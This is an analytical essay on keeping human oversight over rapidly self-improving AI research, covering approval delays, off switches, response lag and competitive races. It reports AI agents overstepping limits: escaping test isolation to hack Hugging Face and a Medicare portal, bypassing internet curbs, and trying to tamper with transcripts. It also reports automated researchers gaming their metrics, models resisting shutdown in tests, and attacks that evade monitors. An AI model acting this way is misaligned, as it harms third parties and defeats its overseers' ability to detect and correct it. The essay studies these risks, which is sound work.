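Drexler suggests using AI systems to help with oversight because human time is scarce. He proposes training models to predict what people would approve of, using news, history, law, fiction and other records of how people judge one another's actions. Such a model could rule out many bad options by itself and refer a decision to a person only when it predicts that people would care about it but cannot confidently predict what they would want.

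This could make approval much faster. If the group in the example needs a day to produce each generation, and a model refers one in 20 to a committee that takes two weeks, the average wait is 0.7 days. The group then completes about 215 generations a year, compared with 24 if the committee reviews every one. The benefit depends on the model referring the right cases. Drexler notes that predicting whether people would approve of an outcome is different from predicting the outcome itself, so a model of approval might flag a harmful plan but miss a harmful accident.

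He also proposes using AI systems to criticise and monitor other AI systems of comparable ability. Some would look for dangerous goals or mechanisms during development, while others would check plans and actions during use and warn people or intervene. The critics might collude with the systems they check. Drexler argues that this would require unusual and fragile conditions, and that independent checks require systems that differ from one another. He concedes that all this "by no means assures the desired outcome".

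Much of this help is meant for applications, where Drexler considers human guidance essential. He thinks basic research needs only loose guidance and minimal oversight, because its results stay inside the laboratory until somebody builds something with them. The same premise can be used to answer the problem of late verdicts. If no new model leaves the laboratory before the reviewers have finished, the company can discard three generations of models, or even 14, before they harm anyone.

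### Keeping research apart from the world

Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be completing cybersecurity tests in isolation gained access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their work, which monitoring partly depends on. Chan and colleagues cite, too, Anthropic's investigation of three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

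Monitoring can itself create the risk of escape. Drexler's definition of monitoring includes observing what finished components can do, and a company that wants to know whether its new model can break into computer systems has to let it try. A defender of Drexler could reply that hacking tests are not basic research, since they exercise skills useful in the outside world, but the tests still fall under his definition of monitoring.

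Drexler claims only that basic research need not affect the world directly, and the cases don't refute that. But they show that labelling a system experimental does not keep it contained. Someone has to build and maintain the separation, and it has to hold even as systems get better at bypassing it. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring certain evaluations and uses of automated research systems to take place on networks with no outside connection.

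Applications may also be harder to separate from research than they seemed in 2019. The same general model can write research code in the laboratory and answer customers' questions, so an improved training method benefits both. A company could respond by using each new model for internal research immediately and requiring approval only for release. However, if a new generation arrived every day and each review took two weeks, the laboratory would always be working with models 14 generations ahead of the latest one approved for release.

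### Automated alignment researchers

People who guide research through metrics also depend on those metrics measuring what they care about. In the worked example, the group could reduce the cost of reaching the test score by finding a training method that improves that score and little else. The company could then produce models faster, but the models would be worse.

One experiment tested a similar arrangement in safety research, in which people chose the metrics and AI systems chose the methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in other models, including deception, power seeking, violating privacy and agreeing with users' false beliefs.

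For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five automated researchers, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model. The researchers could see one another's results and build on them.

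The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance each method closed, as a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, an ordinary average would give it 53%, but the geometric mean would give it zero. This prevented the automated researchers from neglecting the harder tests. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following, and they kept one safety benchmark hidden.

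The top-ranked methods beat the untrained models on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they did better than no treatment in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method outperformed the best human idea on all seven, and the automated researchers took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

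Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The automated score was the best of roughly 150 noisy evaluations, which biases it upwards. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and resources, might also have had better ideas. But the automated researchers cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

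Chen and colleagues ran a further test that bears more directly on Drexler's claim that participation is optional. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the automated researchers choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so starting from the human ideas made no clear difference. People had still chosen the behaviours and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues propose dividing the work this way, with people also refining the methods that the AI systems find.

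The experiment also gives limited support for isolating research. When Chen and colleagues removed the automated researchers' internet access in a test on one behaviour, they detected no drop in performance, although performance did fall when they removed the literature survey. They ran each version only once, so they call the result suggestive.

Even with these precautions, some automated researchers tried to exploit the metrics. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score through random variation. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated review. None of the best methods that Chen and colleagues report came from these attempts, and only one attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard.

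This is encouraging, but Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the researchers and judged which suspected cases were really cheating. If it fails to recognise a kind of cheating, it may dismiss a real case, which is why Drexler wanted independent checks to come from different systems. The true rate could therefore be higher than 2.4%. Chen and colleagues add that their automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that others might manipulate the evaluation itself.

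The choice of metrics also mattered, because the automated researchers' improvements did not carry over to other tests when they optimised for only one benchmark. A blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", as deciding whether a fix works. The paper refers more cautiously to evaluations chosen in advance instead of open-ended human judgement. This caution is justified because fallible people still have to choose the evaluations.

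### Whether oversight can speed up as much as research

The experiment supports Drexler's reply that AI can speed up oversight along with everything else, and so do other results. In *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an automated agent reduced problems such as political bias in other models with minimal human intervention. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) addresses how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. It reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

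Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to what a developer would need during recursive self-improvement. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and raised the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The scores cover only the ten behaviours under study, so they are only weak evidence of overall alignment.

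Chan and colleagues nevertheless judge that using AI systems reliably for oversight "remains an unsolved challenge" and that recent generations have become harder to oversee, though they accept that AI could also accelerate safety research. These positions are compatible because correcting a known fault is only part of oversight. The automated researchers began with a list of faults and tests for each, whereas a monitor also has to notice faults that nobody has listed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has nothing to optimise when a problem is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

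They also limit their conclusions to problems that existing benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and co-authors that, in research that is harder to supervise, flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors pass unnoticed. More capable AI might not help, because it could produce faulty safety research faster than people could find the faults.

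Oversight could also become faster and still fall behind. The worked example depends on how long a review takes relative to a model generation. If AI makes both ten times faster, just as many later models will exist when the review ends. Chen and colleagues raise the concern that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to obtain. Their experiments took half an hour each, but some failures may appear only when an AI system works independently for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably.

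The human part of the review also limits how much AI can speed it up, as Amdahl's law implies. Suppose the two-week review consists of 13 days of testing and one day in which people read and discuss the results. If AI cuts the testing to one day, the review takes two days, and the group that produces a generation of models every day gets only two generations ahead instead of 14. But the review can't take less than a day unless people read less or leave the judgement to AI. If each generation then takes only an hour, the group will again be far ahead, by dozens of generations.

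### What people learn by taking part

Human participation in the research may also be less optional than Drexler suggests. Chan and colleagues warn that people who become less involved in AI research could lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find and correct problems. A researcher who has spent years repairing failed training runs may recognise a suspicious result that a reviewer who has only read summaries would miss. If so, working inside the loop helps people guide and monitor it from outside, and a company that removes them to gain speed might not notice the lost expertise until its experienced researchers have left or lost touch with the work.

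In Drexler's later writing, people still take part in the research. His essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that AI already improves itself in a broad sense, through thousands of tools that each make some research task easier. For example, when software began to calculate gradients automatically, researchers no longer had to derive the training formulas for each family of models by hand. He calls this feedback "human-mediated" because researchers combine the tools and use them to build better ones. He also thinks it is only a matter of time before AI research tasks are comprehensively automated. In *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, he expects that the main question will then be what people should build first, rather than what they can build. Answering that question need not delay the research, but it requires people who understand the options, and so far they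 have gained much of that understanding by doing the research.

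## The view that people can always interrupt, even if slowly

Reviewers who find a fault after the next model exists are too late to prevent that model, but they can still stop further work. Many people find that reassuring enough. Companies own the data centres that AI research runs on, and people pay for the electricity and approve the budgets, so somebody can always turn the machines off. On this view, an intelligence explosion might still happen, but it would last only as long as people let it.

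### The case for a slow stop

The argument is strongest when it requires little of the people involved. They can stop automated research without keeping up with it or understanding the model, because the research needs chips, electricity and money, and taking away any one of these ends it. They can be slow, as long as they act before something irreversible happens. They can also act on weak evidence, because a paused model stays in storage. A false alarm would delay the company, whereas a wrong decision to carry on might be impossible to undo.

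A software-driven explosion looks especially easy to interrupt. The millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues imagine would need an enormous number of chips to keep running, and most of those chips would sit in large data centres. Closing those centres would end the acceleration. A copy of the model on a few stolen servers might still do damage, but it could not continue the research at close to the same pace.

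Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a short version of this argument at a press event in Paris in June 2023. According to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), he said that advanced AI would still run "on a data center somewhere with an off switch", and that people who realise a system is unsafe can simply not build it. Taylor reports that he called the whole idea of a grave threat "preposterously ridiculous". A fuller account in 21st Century Chronicle shows that he was describing a narrower fear that scientists would switch on a superintelligent system and see it take over the world within minutes. He expected progress in small steps, perhaps by way of an AI as capable as a rat's brain. His confidence in the off switch therefore depends partly on his forecast that people will have plenty of time to use it.

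In a related essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that people would be powerless against a self-improving AI from the moment they turned it on. He argues that to improve itself, the system would need faster processors, the infrastructure to feed them and robots to act on the world. Without human cooperation it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". Pinker does not discuss how quickly people would have to withdraw their cooperation. He also observed that no AI program had yet made a move towards taking over the lab. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under test in July 2026 compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. This fell far short of a takeover, but the models did it without anyone agreeing to help them.

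Others also expect AI to develop gradually. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, according to a summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks runaway self-improvement is possible but a slow ramp-up is more likely, and adds that a slow ramp-up could give people a chance to intervene. President Trump has said more bluntly that people "always have something to stop them".

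### The condition a late stop must meet

A late stop is good enough only if it comes before the point of no return. Suppose that an AI agent gains unauthorised access to another company's computers. The response lag begins at that moment. The harm also needs some time to become irreversible, for instance until the agent has copied itself somewhere its owners cannot find. The argument works as long as

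detection + decision + execution < time to irreversible harm

An explosion makes this condition harder to meet, because AI systems get more done in every hour and may become more capable while people are still discussing what to do. If capability doubles at a steady rate, then during the response lag it grows by a factor of

2^(lag / doubling time)

If a stop takes effect seven days after an alarm and capability doubles every four months, capability grows by about 4% in between, so people stop practically the same system that caused the alarm. If capability doubles every two weeks, roughly the pace Chan and colleagues' model reaches after 17 months, it grows by 41%. If it doubles every two days, it grows elevenfold, and the system people stop may be very different from the one they discussed.

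The formula also gives the longest lag that would keep growth during the lag below 10%. If capability doubles every four months, people could take almost 17 days, which is enough time for a committee that meets on weekdays. They would have about 46 hours if it doubles every two weeks, and less than seven hours if it doubles every two days.

"Capability" is a simplified quantity here because it has no agreed scale. An elevenfold increase need not make a system eleven times as dangerous. The danger might barely change through several doublings, then jump when the system learns one new skill, such as getting past a particular kind of security. Time may also run out for reasons other than growth. An agent that never improves can leak a secret within seconds. Fast growth may also harm nobody if the system can't reach anything outside its laboratory, even if its capability doubles every day.

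This view also requires people to stop every dangerous incident in time. If they have a 99% chance of stopping any one incident, and 100 incidents occur independently, the chance that they stop all of them is only 37%. Faster research with more agents would probably bring more incidents, so people would have to become more reliable at stopping each one just to keep the overall risk constant.

### Late detection in 2026

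The attack on Hugging Face shows that detection can account for most of the delay in responding. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, nine days after it began and a week after it ended, and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

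OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time during the attack, but it did not know that it needed to. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk the company gave at a security conference. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. It learned that it was responsible for the attack when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

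Agents can do a lot in that time. Dubach reports about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. That period is longer than the three days usually given for the attack, perhaps because the agents' activity began inside OpenAI's own test. The security company Rapid7 warns that many procedures for detecting and responding to attacks are still designed for human attackers who pause between stages.

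Another case took longer to come to light. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June, and the company learned of it only in August, at least 44 days later. In neither case were the agents building their own successors, so the delays don't tell us how much capability was growing at the time. But they are real detection times from a leading developer, and the formula gives an idea of what similar delays would mean at a faster pace:

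| Response lag | Growth if capability doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every two weeks | Growth if it doubles every two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Seven days | 4% | 41% | 11-fold |
| Nine days | 5% | 56% | 23-fold |
| 44 days | 28% | 9-fold | 4.2 million-fold |

At today's pace, the system is still recognisably similar after even the longest of these delays. At a doubling every two weeks, even a delay like the one in July would matter, and during one like the Medicare delay, several generations of progress would pass before people responded.

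LeCun and Pinker could fairly reply that nothing catastrophic happened. Hugging Face's first notice reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials, and OpenAI has said its products kept working normally. By the condition above, people acted too late to protect that data but early enough to prevent anything much worse. They were in time partly because of what the agents happened to be trying to do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in an August 2026 report that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked. Agents trying to stay hidden or copy themselves could have used the same nine days differently.

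### Faster alarms and faster stops

OpenAI has since shortened the parts of the lag that it can control. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, describes a procedure in which an AI monitor reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The work therefore stops if people hesitate, as it would under an approval step, but the rule causes no delay until there is an alarm.

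In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping jobs on its research computers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company as saying that a job stops making progress within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop it. At July's average rate, agents would complete one or two more actions in that time, compared with about 80 during a full 30-minute review. If an alarm goes off promptly, the whole response now takes about half an hour, which is short enough for every doubling time in the table.

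But the 35 seconds cover only execution, and the half-hour starts only when somebody or something raises the alarm. Scribner reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company is judging an attack it has already studied in detail, and the next one may be harder to recognise.

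According to Scribner, Anthropic reported that its monitoring caught half of malicious behaviour in tests. In another exercise, the company ran 40 specially designed attacks against its monitors ten times each. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 of them. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has since repaired. These attacks were meant to be difficult, so the results do not show how many ordinary incidents go unnoticed, but they do suggest that agents trying to avoid detection may succeed.

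Missed alarms matter much more than the speed of the switch. Suppose a company detects and stops half of its incidents within 31 minutes, while the other half go undetected for nine days, like the attack in July. Its average response lag would be about four and a half days. Cutting the final 35 seconds to one second would make no noticeable difference, but catching half of the missed incidents would cut the average to a little over two days. The average would still obscure the incidents that matter most, because irreversible harm is most likely in those that go undetected longest.

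OpenAI's stated aim is to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If capability doubled every few days, even half an hour might be too long to wait, and such a procedure could act in time when people couldn't. People would decide beforehand which signs should trigger a shutdown, and afterwards whether to restart, but they wouldn't intervene during the emergency itself. That role is closer to setting the aims than to holding a stop button, and it works only if people have thought of the right signs.

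### Stops that did happen

There is also good evidence for this view from 2026. Frontier developers stopped expensive work several times despite strong commercial reasons to continue.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused much of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. For two weeks, the company suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, for the latest models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

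A second, broader pause followed at OpenAI in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, dates the incident to 20 September. By 25 September, the company had stopped that training run and announced a pause in other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This was much faster than in July, when identifying the source of the attack took nine days. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

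The September pause was short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before restarting. On 22 October, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a review, carried out earlier in the year, that had found further weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

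These stops show that a company can suspend its most important frontier research, repair something and start again, as the argument assumes. But every stop came after an incident or a worrying test, and in each case the company was stopping its own work on its own machines. No account of the pauses describes a system trying to continue in spite of them. Shelving a public release also keeps a model from customers without necessarily ending its use in the laboratory, where an intelligence explosion would take place.

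A pause of a given length also forgoes more progress as research speeds up. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week pause forgoes growth of about 8%. If it doubles every two weeks, the same pause forgoes an entire doubling, which a company with close rivals may be reluctant to give up. At that pace, people would also have less time to decide whether to pause.

### Copies and effects beyond the owner's reach

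An off switch controls only the machines connected to it. This is a bigger problem for finished models than for large training runs, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

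Their study, from Brown University, covers how US authorities could stop an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. It begins with the mildest measure, monitoring, which fails if the system hides what it is doing. The operator can disconnect the system or revoke its credentials, but the system may hold others that nobody knows about. The developer can shut down the model, unless copies are already running on somebody else's computers. The owner of the data centre can close the building, but may refuse or be unreachable. The authorities can order network companies to cut the building off, but a single overlooked connection would make this fail. As a last resort, the authorities can cut the electricity.

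Even cutting the power may not work quickly. Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so at short notice, and that an order would probably have to go through the courts. In two recent cases, backup generators or batteries kept data centres running after the centres lost their grid connection. A capable system might also cause several of these failures at once, by falsifying the records its operators rely on or persuading people not to order a shutdown.

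The study deliberately considers only systems that cannot quickly move elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can establish itself on other computers before people can detect it and order the shutdown. The condition on the response lag applies here too, and the time to irreversible harm is the time an agent needs to copy itself. Chan and colleagues also warn that more capable systems might form persistent networks outside their operators' infrastructure.

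How much an escaped copy could achieve depends on the computing power it finds. On Chan and colleagues' central estimate, OpenAI's computers could one day do the work of 20 million researchers. A copy with a thousandth of that capacity could still do the work of 20,000, more than frontier developers employ today. But it would have far fewer chips for experiments and none of the large clusters needed to train a new frontier model, so closing the main data centres would still slow it enormously. The argument that people can always interrupt is therefore stronger for ending an explosion than for removing every system it has produced.

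Some effects also outlast the system that caused them. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* describes an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent does not cancel the payment. Nor does stopping an agent correct the changes it has already made to customer records. The article cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends being ready to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models, because ending the agent's own process may not be enough. Similarly, once researchers elsewhere know about an improved training method, shutting down the model that discovered it changes little.

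Legislators have begun to propose mandatory kill switches, but requiring them would leave much of the problem unsolved. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes a bill, introduced in July 2026 by members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. The bill would not help anyone notice sooner that a halt was necessary. Someone would also have to decide whether to shut down a service that hospitals or banks may depend on, and according to the article, it is unclear whether the supplier or the customer should make that decision. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

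Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare such measures in advance, because progress in an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Preparation can shorten a response considerably, since a court or agency that has already agreed on the evidence and procedure has much less to discuss in an emergency. A 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would build the procedure into chips that run only with a valid licence. If licences lasted a week, a chip whose licence was not renewed would stop within a week, and nobody would have to find the building or switch off its generators. Interruption would become something like a recurring approval step. Scribner reports that the think tank thinks existing versions would need hardening against attempts to get round them, and that countries would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism.

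### Systems that do not accept being stopped

Interrupting an AI system is easier if the system cooperates. A system that pursues a goal may have a reason not to, since it will usually achieve less if someone turns it off. It only needs to foresee that a shutdown would interfere with its goal; it doesn't need to fear death or want power. Two theoretical papers examine how designers might remove this reason.

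In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell consider a robot that aims to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose that the action is worth 10 if the person wants it and −6 if not, and that the robot considers both equally likely. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the robot waits and the person always chooses correctly, it gains 10 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, for an average of 5. In general, with U for the unknown value of the action and E for the average over the robot's beliefs,

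E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is that of the better alternative. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The robot leaves the off switch alone because the person's use of it gives the robot useful information.

This assumes that the robot is uncertain and that it trusts the person's judgement. If the person chooses wrongly with probability p, waiting in the example is worth 5 − 8p, which is better than acting if p is below 37.5%. But if the robot is 95% sure that the person wants the action, acting is worth 9.2 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.8p, so it will wait only if it expects the person to be wrong less than about 3% of the time. A system more capable than its supervisors may well be that confident, and might even be right. If it is confident but mistaken,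 the off switch would be most useful, but the system would have the least reason to respect it.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong study a different problem, which is what a system learns from repeated interruptions. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It often rains, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside. The robot loses rewards whenever this happens, so it may learn to stay inside, even though nobody wanted to change its task. Another system might similarly learn to avoid the person who can switch it off.

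Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do, so that it ends up behaving as if nobody would interrupt it again. They prove that some learning methods already have this property. In Q-learning, for example, the agent judges an action by the best it could do next, even if someone stops it from doing so. Carrying a robot indoors therefore doesn't lower its estimate of the value of going out. In Sarsa, a closely related method, the agent learns from what it actually did next, including what a person forced it to do, so interruptions distort its estimates. A small change to Sarsa corrects this.

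The proofs require the agent to explore enough between interruptions, and they describe what it learns in the long run. They guarantee nothing about an agent facing its first serious shutdown, or about one that already knows what a shutdown is and plans around it. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down in tests, even after being told to allow it. Neither result would automatically carry over to successors. A system that accepts interruption could help design one that doesn't, if nobody requires the successor to pass a test for that property.

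The off-switch game also gives less support to a *slow* stop than it first appears to. The robot that defers to the person does nothing until the person has decided, so the game describes an approval step more closely than a power to interrupt work already in progress. The game also leaves out any loss from waiting. If waiting reduces the robot's payoff by 1 in the example, the robot should still wait when it is only 50% sure, because a correct answer from the person is worth 3 more than acting at once. When it is 95% sure, the answer is worth only 0.3 more, so the robot will act without waiting. People who design such a system face the same tradeoff, and the more valuable they think each hour of research is, the less waiting they will build into it.

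## The view that competition makes delay unaffordable

On this view, competition makes every hour of research more valuable, because companies and states that wait for human approval will fall behind rivals that don't. An intelligence explosion might begin with people in the loop, but competition would eventually lead every company and state to remove them, even if each would prefer to keep them.

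Competition puts the most pressure on approval steps, because they delay every generation of AI systems. Keeping the power to interrupt causes less delay, but a company that fears its rival may hesitate to use that power when it is needed.

### The race as a game

Suppose that two companies, A and B, each choose between waiting for human approval of every generation and going ahead without it. The numbers show what each outcome is worth to them:

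| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B waits for human approval, company A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets nothing by waiting and 1 by going ahead. A therefore does better by going ahead whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both go ahead and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless or thinks human approval is worthless.

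Verification helps because it lets A wait only as long as B does. Suppose that inspectors have a probability q of catching B going ahead in time for A to respond. B gets 4 if it goes ahead and they miss it, but only 1 if they catch it, because both companies then race. Going ahead is therefore worth 4 − 3q on average, while waiting is worth 3, so B should wait if q is above one third.

Inspection can therefore work even if it often fails to catch B, but it has to be more reliable when the gain from going ahead alone is larger. If that gain is 10 instead of 4, the inspectors have to catch B more than 78% of the time. An intelligence explosion could make the gain very large, so it would require better verification than an ordinary commercial race.

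The result also depends on how dangerous the companies think the technology is. If each believes that going ahead alone could end in a disaster that hurts it too, going ahead alone might be worth only 2. Then neither has a reason to go ahead if its rival waits, and each goes ahead only if it expects the other to. If A thinks B will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 3p and going ahead is worth 1 + p, so A should wait if p is above one half. In this version, evidence that the other company is holding back may be enough to persuade each to wait, without any threat of retaliation.

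Real companies also make the choice repeatedly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from July 2026, suggests that trusted assessments of each company's risks could turn the race into something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which all sides slow down step by step. It calls the arrangement very fragile, because one defecting company could start everyone racing again. Repetition also restrains companies only while they expect another round, so a company that expects the next lead to be decisive has little reason to fear retaliation.

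### How much delay a lead can buy

A company that is ahead can wait for a while without losing its lead. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median tenure at the top of a capability index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests was about seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months, according to a 2026 analysis by Edwards and Emberson that Chan and colleagues cite.

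These figures are only rough guides to a company's real lead. A model that loses the top place after seven weeks may have been far ahead or barely ahead when it came out. The index also leaves out the unreleased models that companies use internally, which matter most in an intelligence explosion.

The lead between countries appears to be longer. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from using American algorithms and training on the outputs of American models, so a halt in the United States would slow China too.

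A leader can spend its lead on human approval. If it is L weeks ahead, and each generation needs w weeks of approval that its rival skips, the leader stays in front for n generations as long as

n × w < L

For simplicity, suppose that both companies otherwise build at the same speed and that approval takes two weeks. Rounded to whole approvals, the leads would last this long:

| Lead | Approvals it covers | If building a generation takes six months | If it takes two weeks | If it takes one day |
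|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 3 | 19 months | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Four months | 8 | 4 years | 7 months | 4 months |
| Eight months | 17 | 9 years | 16 months | 8 months |
| One year | 26 | 14 years | 2 years | 13 months |

With six-month generations, a lead of even seven weeks is enough to cover the delays from more than a year and a half of approvals, so a company could hardly claim it has no time for them. With a new generation every day, approvals use up almost a day of the leader's advantage for each day that passes. The competition argument is therefore weak for AI development at the pace of recent years, but becomes much stronger if an intelligence explosion begins.

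As progress accelerates, a delay of the same length also sets a developer back further in capability. Suppose software quality doubles ever faster, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, and a rival follows the same path 4.5 months behind the leader. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the rival starts one doubling behind. After about 17 months, the leader has completed nine doublings and the rival only about four. The rival is still 4.5 months behind, but the leader's software is now about 30 times as good as the rival's, instead of twice as good. If the leader then paused for 4.5 months, it would lose all of that advantage.

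This matters little to a company that only wants to reach the next milestone first, but a great deal to a government that fears what a rival could do with a 30-fold advantage. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace.

But racing does not necessarily protect a lead. The AI Futures Project judges that American companies are far from able to protect their models from theft by a determined foreign state. If a company races to a superhuman system and spies copy it, its rival gets the same system almost immediately. Slowing research while improving security could leave the company further ahead when the lead matters most.

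### Decisions that cannot wait

Some decisions have to happen faster than people can make them. A defender who needed a person's approval to block each action of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been far too late. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence in largely digital fields could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other, but they add that slow procedures in human organisations could still hold the defenders back.

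The competition argument is sound for cyber defence, but it supports only a limited kind of automation. A company can let its defence system cut off a suspicious machine within a second, after people have decided what the system may do. Blocking an intruder doesn't produce a successor model, so the same company could respond to attacks in seconds and still take two weeks to approve its next training run.

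Drexler bases a general reply on this distinction in a chapter of his 2019 report. He accepts that competition will favour direct AI control of tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, where speed can be critical. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and often unclear criteria, so their quality matters more than their speed. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest several excellent options for a person to choose among, so people would benefit from its judgement without handing over control.

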